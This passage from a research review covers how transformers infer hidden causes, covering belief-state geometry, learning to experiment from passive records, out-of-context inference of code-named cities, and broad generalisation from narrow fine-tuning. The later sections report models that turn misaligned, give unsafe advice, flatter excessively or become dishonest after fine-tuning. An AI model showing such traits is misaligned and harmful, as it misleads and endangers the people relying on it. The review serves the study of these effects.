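The average therefore shows which variable is still missing. Averaging the value parts gives a positive number if both effects are capitals, a negative number if both are small letters, and zero if they disagree. The researchers call this the belief coordinate.

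An average is the same for one piece of evidence as for two that agree. The networks recovered most of the difference in their last step, layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size. The variable part of the activations is half as long after two symbols as after one, so rescaling enlarges everything else in them, including the belief. If the variable part made up nearly all of the activations, halving it would double the belief, which is the correct change in log-odds.

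In the withheld context, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the belief grew too little, which explains the excessive caution. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the smaller shrinkage to many slight misalignments between the network's components and found no single faulty step.

### Changing the internal belief

To test whether the networks used the belief coordinate, the researchers added fixed amounts to it and measured the change in the predictions. A belief about a common cause should affect the prediction of the other effect as well as that of the cause. If b is the probability that the cause is A, the probability that the unseen effect is C should be

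P(C) = pb + (1 − p)(1 − b).

With p = 0.8, a network that has seen only B should give A a probability of 0.80 and C a probability of 0.68. If an edit raises its probability for A to 0.94, its probability for C should rise to 0.76. The networks' predictions for A and C followed this relationship closely, and most closely in the context where effects were most reliable.

This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because one edit changed two predictions in the correct proportion. But the researchers compared the two predictions only after a single effect, a case that training covered in every context. In the withheld case, they could check only the prediction of the cause, which the edits changed by about as much as the rescaling step implies.

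The edits also can't show that the networks had learned which variable is the cause. If B caused A and A caused C, with the same reliability at each step, the triplets would have the same distribution. As with the storks, an intervention would distinguish the two graphs. Forcing the first effect to be B would leave the probability of A at 0.5 if A is the common cause, but raise it to 0.8 if B causes A. Mohammadpour and Franke accept that their data can't distinguish them.

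*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) uses artificial data in which a variable's causes determine its value, but the sign may randomly flip before the value is recorded. The variable's effects depend on the recorded value. When an effect appears before the variable in the sequence, a network can use it to help infer whether the sign flipped, and so predict the recorded value more accurately. Arpit proves that the best predictor of recorded values uses effects in this way, and that it estimates the original value less accurately than a predictor that ignores effects. Transformers trained in the ordinary way behaved similarly.

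Arpit treats this as a flaw in training on next-symbol prediction. It is a flaw if the aim is to know what the causes alone would produce, but not if the aim is to predict what was recorded. He addresses it by training on altered copies of the sequences, in which variables other than the direct causes have different values.

### Belief states in other transformers

Mohammadpour and Franke extend earlier research on belief states, which are probability distributions over a source's hidden states given the symbols so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. Before any symbols arrive, an observer who doesn't know the position in the cycle considers 0 and 1 equally likely. After the sequence 01, they are again equally likely, but the observer now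 knows that the random digit is next and that a 0 will follow it. The two belief states differ even though they give the same prediction for the next symbol.

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers distinguish belief states that give the same next-symbol probabilities. They trained one on a source in which every third digit depends on the two random digits before it, then used linear regression to read the belief states from its activations. Distances between the recovered states closely followed distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95), and differences in next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² of 0.31). The Othello networks, by contrast, tended to merge boards that allowed the same next moves. But the regression recovered this transformer's belief states only when it used all layers together, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions.

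In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers matched exact Bayesian probabilities to within 0.001 bits on tasks they could not solve by memorising, while simpler networks of similar capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies a transformer that keeps separate beliefs about two interacting agents. After the researchers replaced its belief about one agent, the network predicted the next symbol almost as well as the unedited network did in its own situation.

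*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved from toy networks to six openly available language models with up to nine billion parameters. The models received long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of which were designed for the study and so were unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Setting the activations to the correct belief state left the predictions about as good as before, but setting them to an unrelated one made the predictions much worse.

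The models had not seen these sources before, but they had ample data to learn from, and their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters of each string. Even then, the main model was typically only about as accurate as a rule that used the last three to five letters. The researchers had also chosen sources that the models could predict well.

### Learning to experiment from records

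A predictor may also learn a procedure for finding causes instead of any particular cause. In 2023, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether an agent could learn such a procedure from passive data alone, despite the argument that such data cannot teach causes.

Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph in each episode. An agent can first set each variable to a high or low value and observe what happens to the others. It is then told which variable to maximise and must choose the best intervention. The researchers generated records of an expert doing this and trained a transformer by behavioural cloning to predict the expert's actions. The transformer took no actions itself during training.

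In the training records, D never influenced E, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the tests, E depended most strongly on a path through D. The agent experimented, found the new influence and used it, and its rewards were close to the best possible. It also matched the optimal actions more often than simple rules such as repeating whichever earlier intervention had produced the highest value of E. Nothing in the network's design made it treat the variables alike, so it had to learn that an influence of D on E works like other influences.

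A similar agent learned which experiments to run. In each episode, it received a list of the five variables that mattered out of ten. When given combinations absent from the records, it quickly learned to intervene once on each relevant variable and leave the rest alone.

Unlike stork counts, these records contain interventions and their outcomes. They also avoid the problem that Ortega and colleagues found with an expert who knows where the prize is, because the learner can see the experiments that justify the expert's final choice. At test time, the agent gathers the same kind of evidence itself. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing, the agents did much worse, even on graphs like those in training.

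The variety of the records was just as important. The main experiment drew on 1,277 graph structures. Agents trained on 428 still generalised to some extent, but less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly on new structures and increasingly overfitted the old ones. Changing the form of the influences did less harm. Agents trained only on linear relations still achieved over 75% of the best possible reward when tested on nonlinear ones.

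### What explanations added

Lampinen and colleagues also used a visual task in which the agent must pick up the odd one out. In each episode, only one property (colour, shape or texture) counts, and the agent cannot see which. It can change one object's colour, for example, pick up the object this makes unique and check for a reward. After three such experiments, it faces objects that are each unique in a different way and must choose the one that is unique in the property that counts. Agents learned this task much better if they also had to predict written explanations of each result during training.

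In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards fitted all three rules. Some agents learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, while others learned to predict explanations about colour or texture. When the researchers later separated the properties, each agent tended to choose by the property in its explanations.

The explanations therefore added the information that the confounded rewards lacked, rather than helping the agents extract a cause from those rewards. A wrong explanation would presumably have been just as effective.

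### A language model with four examples

The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the odd-one-out task in words and put four complete games in the prompt. In these games, only two of the three properties ever earned a reward. The model then played a game in which the third property was correct.

Chinchilla could solve these games only when the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. It wrote its own explanations during the test. The researchers had selected each prompt from ten candidates by its performance on the two familiar properties, so they had not tuned the prompt to the withheld property.

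Chinchilla's performance depended heavily on the examples it was given. In the main test, the expert in the examples always tried colour, then shape, then texture. In a variation, the expert stopped experimenting after finding the correct property, so when texture was the withheld property, the examples contained no experiment on texture and never more than one failed experiment per game. Chinchilla did drastically worse in this case, though Lampinen and colleagues note that more examples might have helped.

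### Later tests of experimentation

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer language models and adults on a related problem. Two of four objects can activate a machine, and depending on the rule, either one is enough or both must be present. Participants choose which objects to test, then name the two objects and the rule.

| | Solved when either object is enough | Solved when both are needed |
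|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |
| Adults | 94% | 67% |

The second rule is harder because testing objects one at a time reveals little. If either object is enough, testing each of the four alone identifies the objects and the rule. If both are needed, all four tests fail, and any of the eleven combinations of two or more objects could be the right one.

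*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern. Most models chose nearly optimal tests when one feature determined the reward but did much worse when two features had to occur together. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. In a longer game with hidden rules, models often failed to improve from one trial to the next unless the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations.

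These studies show that newer models can run useful experiments, but they don't isolate the effect of passive training. Developers had also trained many of these models with feedback on their own outputs. Later models have replaced them all, and the success of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that the difficulty with two-part rules is not permanent.

### New instances of a familiar pattern

Mohammadpour and Franke withheld an inference in one context but trained their transformers on the same inference in two others. Lampinen and colleagues withheld the influence of D on E but included many graphs in which D influenced other variables and other variables influenced E. In both cases, a network could handle the new instance by analogy with those in its training data. The small transformers' embeddings show how this can work. They share directions across contexts, so a mechanism that responds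 to the value part of B in one context also responds to its counterpart in another. There is no comparable analysis of Lampinen and colleagues' agents, but they performed worse when trained on fewer graphs, which fits the same explanation.

A new kind of causal structure would be a different test. Suppose that in a fourth context, B/b and C/c are independent coin tosses that jointly cause A/a. The result is A with probability 0.9 if exactly one of them is a capital, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Neither B nor C alone is then evidence about A. Adding up the separate evidence from each, as in the other contexts, gives A a probability of 0.5 after B and C, but the correct probability is 0.1.

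The training data could still determine that answer if the final symbol were withheld, because triplets in which A/a comes first or second would show how all three variables are related. But the network would have to use that relation in reverse, and no other context would give an example of doing so. Neither study tested a case like this.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews experiments with machines like the one in Samiei and colleagues' study. It reports that earlier agents trained by imitation or reward learned the causal structures they had seen but failed on configurations withheld from training. Not all such agents therefore succeed as Lampinen and colleagues' did, and that success may depend on the varied graphs and systematic experiments in their records. The review adds that none of the systems tested had shown that it could revise its set of possible explanations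 when that set proved inadequate.

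## Language models that infer facts their training data never state

Mohammadpour and Franke's transformers received the evidence about a hidden cause in the same sequence as the question. A language model can also be trained on such evidence spread across many documents, none of which is enough to identify the cause, and then be asked a question in a prompt that contains none of the evidence. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether models can still answer. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out of context" because the evidence is not in the prompt and "inductive" because the model has to combine many observations.

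They were concerned that even if a developer deleted every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data, hints would remain in other documents, and a model that could combine them would recover the fact.

### An unnamed city

The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents. Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a code-named city and another place, usually a known city. For example, one document put City 50337 11,800 km from Santiago, and another put it north of Kinshasa. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so a model couldn't locate a code-named city from its neighbours. Each distance also included a random error of up to 200 km.

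One distance leaves a circle of possible locations around Santiago. A second distance usually narrows them to two points, and a third determines which is correct. The documents contained about 2,500 distances for each code-named city, enough to locate it to within about ten kilometres if the errors are independent. Anyone with a map could therefore identify the city from these distances.

The test questions included none of these documents, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. Over ten training runs, each with new code names, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned the five cities but not which code name belonged to which would have scored 20%. The researchers also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in the city. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, even when the other four came from neighbouring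 countries.

No training document mentioned food, so to answer the question about it, the model has to connect City 50337 with Paris or France and then use what it already knew about French cooking. It could have predicted distances without knowing the city's name, for example by memorising a table or estimating a pair of coordinates. The hidden cause is the city's location, which determines the thousands of recorded distances.

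Treutlein and colleagues also gave a copy of GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned up to 200 of the documents in its prompt. It did no better than the baseline on questions about the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned models identified the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the problem anew for each question. The comparison is not entirely fair, because fine-tuning used far more documents, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

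### Coins and functions

In the coin task, each document reported the result of a single flip. The four coins had neutral names. Two were fair, one was biased towards heads, and one was equally biased towards tails. Each biased coin landed on its favoured side with probability 0.7 in half the training runs and 0.8 in the other half. Telling these two probabilities apart with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 flips, so a model had to combine evidence from many documents.

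The fine-tuned models could usually identify which way a coin was biased and use this to choose a bet. GPT-3.5 couldn't distinguish biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-4, OpenAI's larger model at the time, could. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all the models gave 0.8 a higher probability, whichever was correct. The probability of 0.8 was higher still in models trained on that bias, and this difference let the researchers correctly identify which bias 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about the bias, although their answers were often wrong.

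The models also exaggerated the bias when they predicted coin flips. They gave the favoured side a probability of about 0.82 when the correct figure was 0.7, and about 0.97 when it was 0.8. The correct figures minimise the training loss, so training should have produced them. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the cause is either the models' earlier training on human feedback or an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

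The function task used 19 simple rules, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each rule had a meaningless six-letter name, and each basic training example gave one input and its output. After training, GPT-3.5 could often write the rule as a line of Python code. It could also often work out an input from an output, although it had trained only on predicting outputs from inputs.

Success varied greatly between similar rules. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they had inferred that the rule adds a number but not which number. They also struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. The researchers couldn't explain the gap between x − 1 and x + 5, and they warn that results for single functions are noisy.

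In a harder version of the task, the functions had no names. The researchers chose two of five functions for each model, and each training document showed three inputs and their outputs for one of the two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but they did only somewhat better than the baseline when asked to pick the two functions from a list of all five. A model can apparently use a hidden structure to make predictions without being able to identify it reliably.

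### How much pretraining supplied

In both training and testing, the city models received an instruction stating that a GPS company encodes real cities with ID numbers and that the models had access to the real names. They therefore didn't have to discover that a hidden city existed. They only had to choose among cities they had learned about in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

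That earlier knowledge could also lead the models to the wrong city. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, which is larger and more famous. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. For this reason, Treutlein and colleagues used only large, well-known cities in the main experiment, so the 56% doesn't apply to cities in general.

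The size of the models' errors helps explain this confusion. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, so a model that mistook one for the other would get distances to faraway cities wrong by only about 220 km on average. Even in the main experiment, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models had an average error of 283 km. With errors that large, the training documents provide little evidence for Ankara over Istanbul, and the models can end up choosing Istanbul because it is more famous. But they chose Istanbul even when their training included distances to nearby Turkish cities, where the mistake should have made their predictions much worse, so the preference from pretraining must have been strong.

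In another experiment, which required less specific knowledge, the models learned to define functions with large constants, such as x + 883. They had certainly seen the general form, addition, in pretraining, but they are unlikely to have seen many worked examples of that function, and they learned the constant from fine-tuning.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what fine-tuning changes inside a model. They fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. When they restricted the additional weights to one layer, these weights added nearly the same direction to the activations whatever the text was, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar that was unrelated to the training examples.

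This suggested that the model might need only one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, added to its activations. Wang and colleagues trained such vectors directly, adding them wherever the code name of a city or function appeared, and found that they worked as well as LoRA or better. They propose that the original model already represents the hidden concept and connects it to many other abilities. Fine-tuning would then only have to move the code name's activations towards that concept for the model to answer questions about food or write Python code without further training.

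Some of their results fit this explanation less well. If the vector simply turned a code name into a known concept, it should resemble the difference between the model's activations for the two. For the functions they examined, the resemblance was very low, and vectors trained with different random seeds also had little in common with each other. Different vectors can apparently have the same effect on the answers. The vectors for cities and functions also had no recognisable meaning when the researchers translated them into words.

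The choice of layers also mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer, Gemma showed almost no ability to infer the hidden city or function. They think the additional trainable weights let the model overfit. The simple explanation may therefore apply mainly when the training method limits how much the model can memorise.

### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

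A model can also infer more than its trainers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes the change as affecting the models' behaviour in general, not just their answers about birds.

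The training data fit at least two hidden causes. The writer may be from the nineteenth century, or may be a modern person who likes old bird names. Either writer would give the same answers to every question in the training set.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a model might prefer the first explanation. In this example, 2% of the texts about birds in the pretraining data come from the nineteenth century, and 0.01% come from modern enthusiasts for old names. Both kinds of writer use an old name 90% of the time, while other modern writers do so 1% of the time. The choices of names are independent given the kind of writer.

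| Probability that the writer is | Before any names | After one old name | After three old names |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the nineteenth century | 2% | 65% | 99.5% |
| A modern enthusiast | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Another modern writer | 98% | 35% | under 0.01% |

Three names are enough to rule out an ordinary modern writer. But the nineteenth-century writer remains 200 times as likely as the enthusiast however many names follow, because each name is equally probable under both explanations. More training examples of the same kind would only raise the probability the model assigns to the wrong century.

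Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the same ambiguity arises, and pretraining influences how a model resolves it. The inference is a reasonable guess about who writes this way. It is a mistake only relative to what the trainers wanted, which the examples didn't contain. Training on modern answers to questions about other subjects would be evidence against the nineteenth-century explanation, since the two kinds of writer would answer them differently.

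### How far a narrow lesson spreads

The same ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a model on harmful answers in one field. Bad medical advice could come from an adviser who is careless only about medicine or from one who is careless about everything. Earlier in 2025, Betley and a different group of colleagues had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

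Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely behaviour outside the training subject follows behaviour within it. They fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then asked about subjects such as cooking and home repairs. Across models and training settings, the rates approximately followed

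Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. It turns 16% into about −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. The slope β shows how much of the change carries over to the new subject.

Lowering the learning rate or training for less time reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly because the models learned less of the original behaviour. Changing which layers the researchers trained instead changed the slope, β. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe advice on home repairs that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one.

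By contrast, models trained to excessively flatter people who asked about law flattered people who asked about other subjects at about the same rate, whichever layers the researchers trained. These models seem to have learned flattery as a general trait.

The lines were less reliable for models not used to fit them. When the researchers left out one model and predicted its results from the others, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. A developer also has to measure both rates on some models before the line can predict anything, so the method doesn't show in advance which unexpected traits to look for.

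People find it hard to predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour from its training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 fine-tuning datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each produced. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model reached 86% on the same datasets. The datasets came from an automated search for surprising effects, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary training data have such effects.

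Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that training its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after deploying the model and used the finding to improve the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Differences between models and training runs

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of these, including the coin task, the two models predicted new examples of the training task about equally well, so GPT-4's advantage came from using the hidden fact better. This is limited evidence about the effect of model size, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the two models differed. Both models are also long out of date, and newer ones may well infer such facts more reliably.

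Larger models may also be more likely to generalise in unwanted ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning consistently caused broad misalignment in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. After training on medical data, the correlation between model size and the decline in scores on an alignment benchmark was 0.90 across 12 models.

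This does not necessarily conflict with the clear spread of unsafe advice that Mukherjee and colleagues found in much smaller models, because the two studies measured different things. A model that gives unsafe advice about home repairs after training on unsafe medical advice has generalised to a similar kind of question, and its score on a broad benchmark need not fall. Small models can also develop side effects. Ye and colleagues produced them in a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, and many of the datasets had the same effects on larger models.

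Even a single model can gain and lose this ability during pretraining. The developers of the open model OLMo 3 published copies saved at many stages of its training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned these copies on the city and function tasks. Some copies could name the hidden city or function, but others from nearby stages could not, although pretraining loss and scores on common benchmarks were stable. Ordinary tests also didn't reveal the difference between models that differed only in their random seed.

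Fine-tuning on insecure code was just as unpredictable, making some copies of OLMo 3 more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely. Wen and colleagues suggest that the internal representations this generalisation depends on may break down and recover during pretraining, but they didn't observe this directly.

In a related test, the prompt contained 90 to 102 ordinary biographical facts about a historical figure, but not the name. Once the largest OLMo 3 model had been pretrained on about two trillion words and word fragments, it identified Adolf Hitler from such facts about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next. A copy could thus identify the person reliably and still fail to use that knowledge in its other answers.

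Wording also affects the results. Treutlein and colleagues wrote most of their tasks as Python code because early trials had gone better with code. In the function task, a random name beginning with "py" sometimes led the model to print a technical description of a Python object instead of the rule. The researchers expected hints scattered through ordinary pretraining data to be harder to combine, because the relevant documents would be mixed with many irrelevant ones. But they thought the greater variety of that data might help.

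The number of examples a model needs seems to depend on how much it has to learn from them. The experiment with cities used about 5,000 documents per city, although the researchers didn't look for the minimum. Ye and colleagues changed a model's general behaviour with datasets of about 150 examples. To identify a city, a model must combine many noisy distances, whereas a small dataset may be enough to make it adopt a way of answering it already learned in pretraining.
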